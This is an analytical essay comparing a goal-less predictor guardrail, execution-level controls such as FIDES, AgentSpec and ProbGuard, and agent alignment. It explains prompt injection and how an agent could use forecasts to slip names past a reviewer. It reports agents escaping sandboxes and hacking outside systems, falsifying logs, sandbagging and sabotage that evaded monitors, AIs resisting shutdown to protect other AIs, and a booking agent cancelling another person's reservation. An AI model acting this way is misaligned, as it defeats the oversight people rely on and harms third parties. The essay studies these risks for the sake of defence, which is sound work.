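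If the board keeps asking the predictor which step would most increase the company's market share, and takes that step each time, the board and the predictor still form an agent together, because acting on each honest answer moves the company towards that goal.

Yudkowsky gave a rough way to recognise this kind of goal-seeking. If a person gets food in one environment and again in a quite different one, something inside the person must in effect be searching for actions that lead to food. The agent with the report behaves similarly when a gate checks its actions. If the gate blocks a draft with names in it, the agent submits one without them, and if the publishing tool is down, it may email the file, so the report still gets out. The gate alone doesn't do this, because it only passes or refuses what it receives.

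A veto therefore blocks some of the agent's actions without changing its goal. This is not a problem when the goal is to produce a clean report, but an agent that aims to expose somebody will keep looking for a way to do it that the gate does not block.

A predictor and those who act on its answers can also cause harm together when none of them aims at it. Gwern gives the example of navigation apps. Each app only answers questions about routes, but so many drivers follow the answers that traffic patterns change. In some places this can make driving worse for everyone through Braess's paradox, in which individually sensible route choices make journeys slower overall. Checking one driver's route at a time would not reveal the problem.

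### Where the risk can go

When the predictor only advises, the risk can move into the agent's *choice of questions*. An agent determined to publish could ask how likely a complaint is within a week, receive an accurate answer of 1 percent, and go ahead, although the harm will come in the third month. With a gate, the designers fix the question in advance, but the agent still decides what to propose and in what order. It could publish the table of illnesses today and a list of each village's residents by age next month, and each file might pass if the gate considers it alone. LawZero plans to have its predictor examine an agent's history as well, which should help with such sequences.

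Designers can also ask a predictor the wrong question by accident. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* distinguished between asking what would happen if people implemented an action and asking what would happen if the program output it. If users would probably ignore a deadly plan, the risk from printing it may be low even though the risk from following it is very high. When predictions are used to screen plans for an automatic system, designers should ask what would happen if the plan were carried out, since no person will decide whether to follow it.

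Good forecasts can also make a harmful plan work better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent wants to hide names from a human reviewer and knows three ways to do it. The reviewer would notice the names with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on the method. An agent that picks a method at random succeeds 40 percent of the time. If it can ask the predictor how likely the reviewer is to notice the names under each method, it picks the last one and succeeds 70 percent of the time. The predictor answered honestly, and a less accurate one would have helped the agent less. An untrusted agent with access to the forecasts can misuse them just as a person can.

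A pure veto reveals less, because the agent learns only whether an action passed. But an agent that submits twenty variations and sees which ones pass still learns something about the gate, and it would learn more if each refusal came with a detailed reason.

Lastly, people may give the system more authority because they believe that someone has made it safe. Gwern argues that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described doing this on purpose. When a program answers a question reliably, he lets it act on the answer with as little human input as possible, because there is always more work to do. He had learned from many errors how to do this safely, but he still got surprises. Karnofsky similarly suggested in his own plan that a tool could gain more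 autonomy in collecting data as experience showed that people could safely skip some reviews.

Competition adds to the pressure to remove humans from decisions. Gwern points out that if a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. As the machine improves, its owners gain more by removing the human. Language models have also moved from prediction to action, as developers trained them to continue text and then connected them to email, databases and code.

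Removing people from a system does not always make each decision more dangerous. Gwern's other example is advanced chess, in which a human and a program play as a team. Human choices once improved the programs' play, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. But chess has a clear result and all the relevant information is on the board, whereas a human reviewer of reports may know things about the village that are not in any program's records.

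Gwern also argues that agents will be better at predicting, because they can choose which data to gather and how long to think about them. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, given enough experience to learn when acting is useful. This argument does not establish how large the gap would be. A large gap would make it harder to meet LawZero's requirement that the guardrail be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

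### When the pair does more harm than the agent alone

A small calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose that the agent alone attempts N harmful actions in a year and that each succeeds with probability s, so the expected number of harms is N × s. Adding a predictor changes three quantities:

- c is the share of harmful actions that the pair stops.
- u is the factor by which forecasts raise a harmful plan's chance of success.
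- m is the factor by which people give the agent more to do.

There are now m × N attempts. A share 1 − c of them get past the check, and each of those succeeds with probability u × s. Dividing the new number of harms by the old one cancels N and s, and the pair is safer only if

(1 − c) × u × m < 1

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent working alone attempts 100 harmful actions, each with a 20 percent chance of success, and so causes 20 harms on average. A predictor is then added that stops 80 percent of harmful actions (c = 0.8), but its forecasts raise the success rate of the rest by half, to 30 percent (u = 1.5). The operators, reassured by the check, give the agent four times as much work (m = 4), so it now attempts 400 harmful actions. The predictor stops 320 of them, and 30 percent of the remaining 80 succeed, which makes 24 harms. The product (1 − c) × u × m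 is 1.2, so the pair causes 20 percent more harm than the agent alone.

If the predictor can only veto and use stays the same, u and m are both 1, and any c above zero reduces harm. Rearranging the inequality shows that the pair breaks even when c, the share that the check stops, equals 1 − 1/(u × m).

| Situation | u | m | Share the check must stop to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure veto, same workload | 1 | 1 | 0% |
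| Pure veto, four times the work | 1 | 4 | 75% |
| Agent sees forecasts, four times the work | 1.5 | 4 | 83% |
| Agent sees forecasts, twenty times the work | 1.5 | 20 | 97% |

A better predictor can make the pair safer, but it may also change the workload and u. At u = 1.5, raising c from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the workload that the agent can take on before the pair becomes worse, from about 3.3 times the original to about 6.7 times. If the operators respond by increasing the workload from four times the original to ten, the product rises from 1.2 to 1.5. The more accurate predictor may also help harmful plans more, which would raise u.

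The formula assumes that all harms are equally severe and that the three quantities are independent, and neither assumption is likely to be true. Operators who trust a guardrail may give the agent more work and riskier work, such as making payments instead of writing reports. The plans that benefit most from forecasts may also be the most likely to get past the gate.

Whether m should count against the pair at all is also debatable. In the example, harm per task falls to 30 percent of its old level, and total harm rises only because the agent does more tasks. The pair may have prevented harm overall if the extra work would otherwise have gone to careless people or to an agent with no guardrail, but the extra harms are new if nobody would have trusted a machine with that work before. Zhao and colleagues gave each agent the same tasks with and without predictions. That fixes m at 1, which is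 right for measuring the predictor's effect, but it means their results cannot include harm from greater trust.

### Whether moving the goals makes them easier to inspect

LawZero can grant much of this and still claim a gain, because it deliberately moves the goals into a scaffold whose code people can audit. A drive that a network picked up in training is spread over its parameters, and people may not know it is there. But a goal in the scaffold is a written instruction, so an auditor can read it, find out who approved it, and change it. The same is true of the limit on predicted harm and the list of actions that the gate must examine.

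This argument is strongest for an agent built from predictions. In the report example, the scaffold would contain three options and a rule for choosing among them, and a reviewer could read all of it in an afternoon. If the rule gave too little weight to privacy, the reviewer could identify the line responsible.

A more ambitious task makes the audit harder. Killing everyone would satisfy an instruction to prevent human suffering, yet the instruction is easy to read and most people would approve of it. To catch the problem, an auditor has to do more than read the instruction. The auditor has to work out what plans a search would find for it, and probably needs the predictor to do that.

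A scaffold also needs a source of options to choose from. People can write down three ways to handle a report, but nobody can list the ways to cure a disease. For that, the scaffold would need a trained model to suggest candidates, and that model could have picked up drives of its own. People could still read in the code how the scaffold chooses among the suggestions, but not why the model suggested those and left out others.

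The argument is much weaker for a veto over someone else's agent, which is LawZero's main intended use. The agent's goals stay in its own trained network, and adding a veto doesn't make that network easier to inspect. An auditor can confirm that the gate checks every payment and refuses those above the threshold, but can learn almost nothing about why the agent proposed them. The veto is still an improvement on the agent alone, provided that the operators do not treat an audit of the gate as an audit of the whole system.

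Explicit code does help keep u low. An auditor can check that the agent receives a bare refusal with no probabilities attached, and that it cannot submit the same plan in a hundred versions. A daily cap on actions would also limit m. But managers with deadlines and competitors decide whether to raise that cap, or to stop having a person read the reports before they go out. An auditor would have to look beyond the scaffold to find out how much authority the agent has gained, by checking the permissions on its account and how many human reviewers are still employed.

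## The view that the boundary belongs at execution

The permissions on an agent's account stop some actions no matter why the agent proposes them or what a predictor forecasts. People who work on computer security tend to put the safety boundary there. They assume that any agent may at some point attempt something harmful, so they concentrate on what the software around it allows. Their main controls would apply to the report with private identifiers as follows:

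- *Permissions* limit what an account can do. The agent could write drafts but not publish them.
- *Isolation* confines the agent to a closed environment (a *sandbox*) that holds copies of the records it needs and has no connection to the internet.
- *Data-flow limits* restrict where information may go. Nothing from the medical register could go to a public website.
- *Human approval* holds back a step that nobody can undo, such as publication, until a person agrees to it.

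None of these controls requires anyone to settle whether a predictor can be free of goals.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

The case for these controls is strongest against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and it may follow an instruction in the email as if the user had typed it. The attack is *indirect* when the text comes from a source such as a web page, a document or a mailbox. Partway through a task, even an agent with excellent training could start working for a stranger who emailed its user.

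Developers mostly defend against this by training models to resist such instructions and by filtering what goes in and out. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) object that these defences cannot guarantee that they will catch an attack. Developers often also ask people to confirm actions, but people who see many such requests tire and start approving them without much thought. The paper, from Microsoft, instead proposes FIDES, a system that labels data and checks the labels before every important action.

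In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. With FIDES, the request could go through these steps:

1. The agent calls a tool that reads the mailbox. The tool labels the emails as untrusted, because outsiders can write to the mailbox, and attaches a list of the people who may read them.
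2. FIDES stores the emails in memory and gives the model that plans the task only a name for them, such as "emails_0". The planning model never reads the malicious instruction.
3. The planning model asks a separate, quarantined model to summarise whatever is stored under that name. The quarantined model has no tools, so the instruction could spoil the summary but could not send anything.
4. The planning model asks to send the stored summary to the manager. FIDES checks that the decision to send and the address both came from trusted text, which they did, since the user supplied them. It also checks that the manager may read everything that went into the summary.

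If the planning model had read the emails itself, FIDES would have treated everything it did afterwards as untrusted and blocked it from sending the summary. Data combined from several sources carries the restrictions of all of them. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one email, and Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks that includes prompt injection attacks. With suitable rules enforced, FIDES stopped every attack in the set. Without the rules, every design they tested, including FIDES, was open to practical attacks, so the protection came from the rules and not from the models' ability to resist. The rules would normally make an agent less useful, but hiding untrusted text recovered some of the loss. With the rules enforced, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks on average than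 a basic agent when both used the GPT-4o model, and 16 percent more with o1, a reasoning model.

The guarantee covers information the agent passes on directly, but an outsider who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, might still infer something secret. Preventing this completely would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive.

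FIDES runs as part of the agent's own software. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes enforcing data-flow rules in the underlying databases instead, so that administrators can set the rules without depending on each agent's developer.

### A bank transfer and a rule

Other designs check the action itself. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for writing such checks as rules. Each rule specifies an event, a condition to test when the event occurs, and a response.

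Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. AgentSpec intercepts the planned transfer before any money moves and checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If Bob is the user's son, the transfer goes through. If the agent has picked a new colleague who is also called Bob, AgentSpec pauses the transfer until the user approves it or ends the task. Other rules might stop the agent or carry out a prepared safe action. A rule can also make the language model reconsider its plan, although this partly returns the decision to the agent.

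Wang and colleagues first wrote the rules by hand, from descriptions of the risks in the tests. They gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions of 25 types, and by their counts the agent tried to run code in 422 cases. AgentSpec flagged 333 of these programs. Of the 89 it did not flag, 58 belonged to two types where the code did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. If those 58 are excluded, AgentSpec flagged 91 percent of the programs. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, judged about one in six harmless, and let those run.

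A simulated household robot did even better. Without AgentSpec, it carried out dangerous instructions in nine of the ten hazard categories, including 79 percent of the instructions that involved breaking or dropping things. With AgentSpec, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 59 to 54 percent. A simulated car using AgentSpec obeyed the traffic rules every time in eight driving scenarios. The checks took a few milliseconds.

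These are very good results, but people who already knew the hazards wrote the rules. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote them from a few examples, the rules for the robot caught only about 71 percent of the hazards, and the rules for the car prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. One rule was supposed to keep unsuitable objects off a lit stove, but it didn't cover a kettle full of wine, which is dangerous to heat. Another banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. The same action can be useful or harmful depending on what is in the kettle and where it goes, so a rule has to account for both.

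### Putting a forecast inside the enforcement layer

Some harms result from steps that are each acceptable. For example, a household robot turns on the stove, then leaves the kitchen to collect a parcel. Both actions are allowed, but the robot must not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A rule that takes effect at the ten-minute mark may leave too little time to prevent a fire.

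*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, adds a forecast to deal with this. The system describes each situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one situation followed another in recorded runs. The counts give a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next situation depends only on the present one. ProbGuard uses this model to calculate the probability that the robot will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold θ.

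To see how the calculation works, suppose (with invented numbers) that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on next turns it off 60 percent of the time and leaves the room 40 percent of the time. If it leaves, it returns in time on 90 percent of occasions and stays away too long on the other 10. Turning off the stove ends the danger. Let k be the probability of staying safe from the kitchen, and a the probability of staying safe once the robot is away. Then

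k = 0.6 + 0.4a and a = 0.9k

Substituting the second equation into the first gives k = 0.6 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.94, so a ≈ 0.84. With θ at 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene only when the robot left the kitchen, well before the ten minutes were up.

This predictor is only a table of frequencies, so nobody selected its answers for their effects. It is about as free of goals as a predictor can be. Wang and colleagues point out that it will still misjudge the risk if the chosen facts leave out something that matters.

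ProbGuard can respond in two ways. It can stop the agent, which amounts to a veto, or it can add a warning to the agent's instructions and let the agent decide, which is advice. The researchers tried both on a household agent that ran on the GPT-4o mini model:

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
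| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest veto nearly eliminated unsafe outcomes, but the agent finished only about one task in ten. A fairer measure is the number of unsafe outcomes per 100 completed tasks, which was about 68 with no monitor, 25 with the strictest veto and 29 with warnings. Warnings did almost as well as the veto and left the agent far more useful. However, this agent was careless, not hostile, and one that wanted to start a fire could ignore the warnings but not the veto.

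In tests with a driving simulator, the choice of threshold mattered just as much. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms on safe drives. At 0.5 it raised false alarms on 75 percent of the safe drives, and at 0.7 on all of them. The researchers built each model from only 30 recorded runs. They would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving models to guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the forecast was within 10 percentage points of the true value, so the evidence that these forecasts are accurate comes from the tests and not from a proof.

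### What a fixed rule can and cannot express

Once a rule depends on a forecast, it is no longer independent of a predictor. It would be useful to know which harms a designer can prevent without one. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives a mathematical answer, illustrated by an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three policies:

- The assistant must never pay any recipient more than a set amount in one day.
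- It must send nothing after the user withdraws its access.
- It must never email personal information to a recipient who is not on an approved list.

A program can enforce the payment limit perfectly by keeping a running total for each recipient and day. If the limit is $500 and Bob has already received $300 today, the program blocks another $250. The rule about withdrawn access is even easier to enforce, because the program only has to record one event. But no simple test can establish whether an email contains personal information, so someone or something has to judge, and will make mistakes.

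Ray proves that a gate that checks actions before they happen, and never interferes with acceptable ones, can enforce a policy only if every violation occurs at a definite step that the gate can recognise. The policy "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" fails this test. A missing confirmation might still arrive later, so the gate can never detect a violation, and even if it could, it could not reverse a payment already made.

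For policies that need a judge, Ray derives a limit on how well any gate can perform. Given the information available before the action, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false alarms, and no rule or combination of judges using the same information can go below it. Once a gate reaches that limit, only more information can improve it. This result assumes that blocking an action does not affect what the agent proposes next. An agent that revises a blocked draft and tries again breaks the assumption, so Ray treats that case separately and warns that tests without a working gate may not predict how the gate will perform.

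In the report example, a fixed rule can reliably block any file that contains a field marked "private", but it would let through the table of illnesses by village, which has no such field.

A data-flow limit has the opposite problem. Every total in the report comes from confidential medical records, so the usual rule for combining labels makes the totals confidential too, and the whole report is unpublishable. Somebody therefore has to *declassify* the totals, or lift the restriction on them. FIDES can relax its restrictions for types of data that carry very little information, such as a yes-or-no answer, but the amount of information is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A yes-or-no answer to "Does the one resident of this age have HIV?" reveals a person's HIV status. The person who declassifies the village table has to judge what it would reveal, which is the judgement the fixed rule was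 meant to avoid.

Fixed rules can prevent some harm that arises over several steps, if they take the agent's earlier actions into account. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy system of this kind, and one of its example rules forbids an agent to upload a file that it copied from a named source and has not rewritten since. A designer could similarly forbid an agent to publish residents' ages in any village whose illness table was already public, but the designer would have to think of that combination first. Such rules can also easily be too narrow. The upload rule stops applying once the agent has rewritten the file, even if the new version reveals just as much.

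*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods. Before any tool runs, it checks the agent's whole plan against nine fixed rules, searches it for things like passwords and sensitive files, and calculates a learned risk score between 0 and 1. The score adds a graded warning for plans that break none of the rules but might still worry a careful reader. NEXUS also tracks what the agent has accessed, attempted and spent during a conversation.

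### What enforcement costs

Even a correct refusal can leave the user's task unfinished. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes keeping each action safe from completing the whole task safely. It finds that systems that reliably block unsafe actions do not necessarily complete tasks safely, and that no current system reliably does both at scale. The survey rates monitors such as AgentSpec and ProbGuard as the best combination of practicality and proven benefit, but their guarantees cover only one step or a short sequence of steps.

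*The Verifier Tax* (2026) compares three designs for agents that use tools, one of which checks each action against a policy, and reports a persistent gap between safety and capability. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), however, describes cases in which fixed checks made agents both safer and more successful. The blocked actions would have corrupted records without anyone noticing, making it impossible for the agent to complete its task correctly. For instance, an airline's agent that cancels the wrong booking may be unable to restore the seat, but if a check blocks the cancellation, the agent can still find the right booking.

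Whether enforcement helps the user overall therefore depends on how often the blocked action would have ruined the task anyway. It probably does when a rule protects something the user also wants to protect, but a rule that protects somebody else, such as the villager in the table, may well leave the user worse off.

### Isolation that was not there

Some of these boundaries failed in 2026, according to company accounts summarised by Lu and Bengio (2026) in *AI Safety*. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated environment for security tests, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests run by outside contractors, after a configuration error left the test machines connected to the internet.

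Neither failure involved a rule that was hard to interpret. "No access to the internet" is about as clear as a rule can be, and a computer can enforce it without judgement. In Anthropic's case, the people in charge believed the rule was in force when it was not. Proofs about what a gate can enforce assume that every action passes through it. Somebody has to make that true on each machine and keep it true as the software changes.

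An engineer can check for a configuration error by trying to connect to an outside address before the agent starts. This test wouldn't reveal an unknown flaw, so designers also need a way to notice when an agent has got out. The record of noticing is poor. According to Lu and Bengio, an OpenAI team observed some unauthorised internet access in May but did not recognise its significance, and a broad investigation began only on 19 July. Anthropic discovered its incidents later, when it reviewed old tests.

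These were security tests, in which the agents had instructions to break into things. Lu and Bengio add a more ordinary case, which ABC News reported in Australia. A man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent removed the person at the front of the queue and could not undo this when the man objected. Whoever built the booking system had left out a basic check of whether the agent had the right to cancel other people's reservations. That check would have prevented the harm.

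A predictor might have helped at the gym. If asked how likely the action was to deprive another customer of a place, it would probably have given a high number, even though nobody had written a rule about waiting lists.

### When layers fail together

Fixed rules and predictors miss different things, so it makes sense to use both. Lu and Bengio describe the two as complementary, although Bengio leads the effort to build the predictor. In their design, Scientist AI's predictor estimates the consequences of a proposed action, while separate checks establish whether the agent is authorized to take it and whether the target is the intended one. The surrounding software can then allow the action, add restrictions, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or fall back on a safer option. For a software patch, the predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault or interrupt an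 essential service, and the permissions determine which machines the agent can patch.

They also recommend a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel. The agent would have difficulty hiding from the monitor because it cannot write to it or detect it through any response.

The layers add less protection the more often they fail on the same occasions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10 percent of cases if they always fail on the same occasions. Dung and Mai compare ways of training and designing AI systems, including Scientist AI, and find that many of them share weaknesses. The comparison leaves out monitoring and other run-time controls, but Dung and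 Mai consider these promising additions because they work so differently.

A predictor and a fixed rule work differently, but some drafts are hard for both. Suppose that 50 out of 100 harmful drafts contain a field marked private, and that the other 50 cause harm only through their meaning, like the village table. In this invented example, a rule that blocks marked fields stops all of the first 50 and none of the others. A predictor stops 95 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second, or 80 percent overall.

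The filter misses half of all harmful drafts and the predictor misses a fifth. Together they miss 17.5 in 100, rather than the 10 expected if their failures were independent, because every draft that gets past the filter is a difficult one. The predictor alone misses 20, so adding the filter prevents only 2.5 leaks per 100 harmful drafts. The filter helps much more when the predictor breaks down or is compromised by a prompt injection, because the filter still stops the 50 drafts with marked fields.

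Layers can also share a source of error. Anthropic's agents had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A predictor that received the same description and treated it as true would reasonably have given a low probability that any real organisation would come to harm. The same mistake would then have defeated both the isolation and the forecast. LawZero's method of treating statements as claims might help, because it leaves open whether a machine is offline when its operators say it is. Giving the predictor a direct measurement of the network traffic would help more.

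The gate, the predictor and the human reviewer may also all rely on one log of the agent's activity. If they do, anyone who can falsify the log can mislead all three. Lu and Bengio report that some of OpenAI's agents had developed ways to falsify their logs. About 7 percent of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

People also make the layers less independent. The team that forgets to mark small villages as sensitive may also leave the identification of patients out of its description of harm, and then neither the filter nor the predictor will check for it. A reviewer who is told that the filter passed a draft and that the predictor put the risk at 1 percent is less likely to read it carefully. Designers could keep the human check more independent by having the reviewer decide before seeing either result, though this would take more of the reviewer's time.

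An agent that keeps trying makes all of this worse, since it needs to find only one action that gets past every layer. It helps if the agent stops on its own. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while in another, a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped.

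## The view that the boundary belongs in the agent itself

The newer model stopped although no gate or forecast blocked it. Presumably its training had made it less willing to attack a real organisation, so the outside checks had nothing to block. On one view, the boundary belongs in the agent, so developers should first build an agent that does not propose harmful actions and then add outside checks in case they have failed. Bengio's longer-term plan also puts the boundary in the agent, but he would replace the agent with a new one built from a predictor's answers. He hopes that an agent built from honest predictions will act safely.

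### Alignment first, checks second

Researchers call an agent *aligned* if it pursues what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with its GPT-6 Astra model in September, describes alignment as "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and monitoring as "an additional layer of protection". In its account of preparing for the launch, OpenAI calls the safeguards that detect and contain unauthorised actions "a second layer of defense". Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI research vice-president, told reporters that people must be able to trust models more as they do more on their own. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), she said that OpenAI had therefore taught Astra "to stay in bounds of what the user intended".

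The argument for this order is that an agent's aims determine how it uses everything else, including a forecast. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. Likewise, forecasts that help a dishonest agent hide names from a reviewer could help an honest one tell the reviewer where to look.

Alignment also makes advice more valuable. In the earlier example with 20 harmful drafts, advice left 14 leaks and a veto left 4. An agent that cared about privacy would check every draft and heed every warning, so advice would also leave only 4. It would probably also write fewer than 20 harmful drafts.

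Good aims are not enough, because a well-meaning agent may not realise that a table of village data identifies someone. Aims can also change after training. *Math for AI safety* notes that in the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents got their goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a person.

OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, after changes ranging from the choice of training text to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But Astra has more control over its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. If the monitor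 that raised the flags reads the chain of thought, part of the drop could be because misbehaviour has become harder to detect.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it had asked for evasion. But it acknowledges in Astra's system card, its technical safety report, that models can recognise when they are being tested, which limits what alignment tests show.

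Better alignment could therefore come with weaker monitoring, and the two effects might cancel out. Suppose an agent attempts 20 harmful actions and a monitor catches 80 percent of them, so 4 get through. If new training halves the attempts to 10 but lowers the monitor's catch rate to 60 percent, 4 still get through. A predictor that estimates what an action will do relies less than the monitor on the agent's written reasoning, so its accuracy should fall less as agents get better at hiding it.

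OpenAI said in August that its second layer uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. During training and evaluation, the company expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

Bengio doubts that correcting existing agents will make them safe enough. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he compared this work to a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing. He cited experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Models get no obvious reward for this behaviour, so he suspects that they learn it by imitating people, who protect those like themselves. A language model that monitors an agent might protect it too, and Bengio likened such a monitor to a prison guard who can be corrupted. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin,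 understood that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, and asked why a company that did not trust a model would trust it to monitor itself.

Wiblin also explained why some researchers prefer to improve existing agents. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent and fixing the worst problems would lower it to 10 percent, those fixes would remove 40 percentage points of risk. A better design that eliminated the remaining risk would remove only another 10. Bengio replied that people should pursue both, but he considers even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe unacceptable.

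If alignment comes first, a goal-less predictor has a secondary role, which is to inform an agent that already means well and to catch some of the harmful actions that training failed to prevent. The less developers can trust their evidence of alignment, the more the predictor matters. It would matter most if an agent had passed its alignment tests by recognising that it was being tested.

### Asking about success and safety together

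Bengio's alternative starts with the predictor estimating how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Anyone who has these estimates for all possible actions can turn them into a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. In Wiblin's 80,000 Hours interview, recorded on 16 April 2026, Bengio said his presentations had focused too much on predictors that do not act, when the world wants agents. LawZero plans to build the guardrail first, then an agent that follows such a policy.

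One of his examples is an agent that chooses scientific experiments. The user's goal is to find out which of several theories is right, and the safety goal is to avoid harming people. The agent could learn the effects of actions from records of what other agents did and what happened next, so it would not need reinforcement learning.

There are two natural ways to get a policy from the predictor, and Bengio's remarks fit both. The scaffold can carry out the action with the highest probability of achieving both goals. Or it can ask which action an agent probably took, given that both goals were achieved, and draw an action at random according to the answer. If G is the user's goal, S the safety goal and a an action, Bayes' rule gives

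P(a | G, S) = P(a) × P(G, S | a) / P(G, S)

Here P(a) is how likely the action was before anyone considered the goals. *Math for AI safety* describes a related approach from theoretical neuroscience that represents a goal as a probability distribution. Choosing an action then becomes the same kind of calculation as updating a belief.

Both methods use the joint probability of success and safety, which can favour a risky action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scaffold has three options for the report on illnesses by village, and that success and safety are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

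| Action | Gives readers what they need | Exposes nobody | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the table as it stands | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Merge the small villages first | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Publish only national totals | 0.30 | 0.999 | 0.30 |

Publishing the full table has the highest joint probability, although it is ten times as likely as merging the villages to expose someone. Over 100 such reports, publishing the table would satisfy the readers 90 times and expose somebody 10 times, while merging the villages would satisfy them 70 times and expose somebody once. Publishing would still have the highest joint probability until its probability of safety fell below 0.77. If the scaffold instead drew an action at random, with all three equally likely beforehand, it would still publish the full table about 45 percent of the time.

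This happens because, under the joint probability, a disappointing report is as bad as one that reveals a patient's illness. A *safety floor* removes this trade-off. The scaffold first rejects every action whose probability of safety is below the floor, then picks the remaining action most likely to succeed. With a floor of 0.95 it merges the villages, and with a floor of 0.995 it publishes only the national totals.

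The first action ranks above the second whether or not success and safety are independent, because its probability of achieving both is at least 0.80 and the second's is at most 0.70.

Bengio's design can include a minimum safety standard. He said in the interview that society should decide how much risk the guardrail allows, and the design Lu and Bengio describe applies explicit safety criteria before any consequential action. In this version, a high chance of success cannot make up for failing the safety criteria, as it can when the scaffold only ranks actions by joint probability.

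### Whether the guarantees carry over

Bengio claims that the mathematics behind the predictor's guarantees also works for the agent. He told 80,000 Hours that both would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a harmful and challenging goal, meaning one that a network with random starting values could achieve only by incredible luck. The July safety case from Bengio and colleagues covers only the predictor. LawZero does not appear to have published a proof for the joint-probability policy by early October 2026, so for now the claim has to be judged against the conditions of the July proof.

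That proof relies on the idea that, if training never rewarded the predictor's errors, many of them would contribute to the same harm only by a remarkable coincidence. But searching through possible actions for a high score is itself a form of optimisation, and it tends to find actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. Even if the errors were scattered and served no aim, the search could select one after another, and they would then contribute to the same harm without any coincidence.

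Putting the boundary in the agent also requires a more robust definition of harm, because an agent that searches for ways to satisfy a safety goal as worded may find actions that fit the wording and still hurt people. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimisation would, on its own, arguably solve the alignment problem. They consider an imperfect definition adequate for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis.

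For open-ended tasks, the scaffold needs a trained policy to suggest actions, and Bengio wants this policy and the guardrail to be the same neural network, answering different kinds of question. Yet the July paper forbids any training signal that favours a predictor for its consequences, even predicted ones. The network could learn from old records which actions came before a success, because that is ordinary prediction, but rewarding it for proposing actions that it expects to succeed would seem to break the rule.

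It may be possible to keep the two kinds of learning apart. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a search outside a predictive network that chooses which forecasts to report when several would be consistent with their own effects. The network is trained only for accuracy, as long as no signal from the search's choice flows back to it. A similar barrier might protect the predictor inside an agent, though it would be harder to maintain in a network that must also learn the policy.

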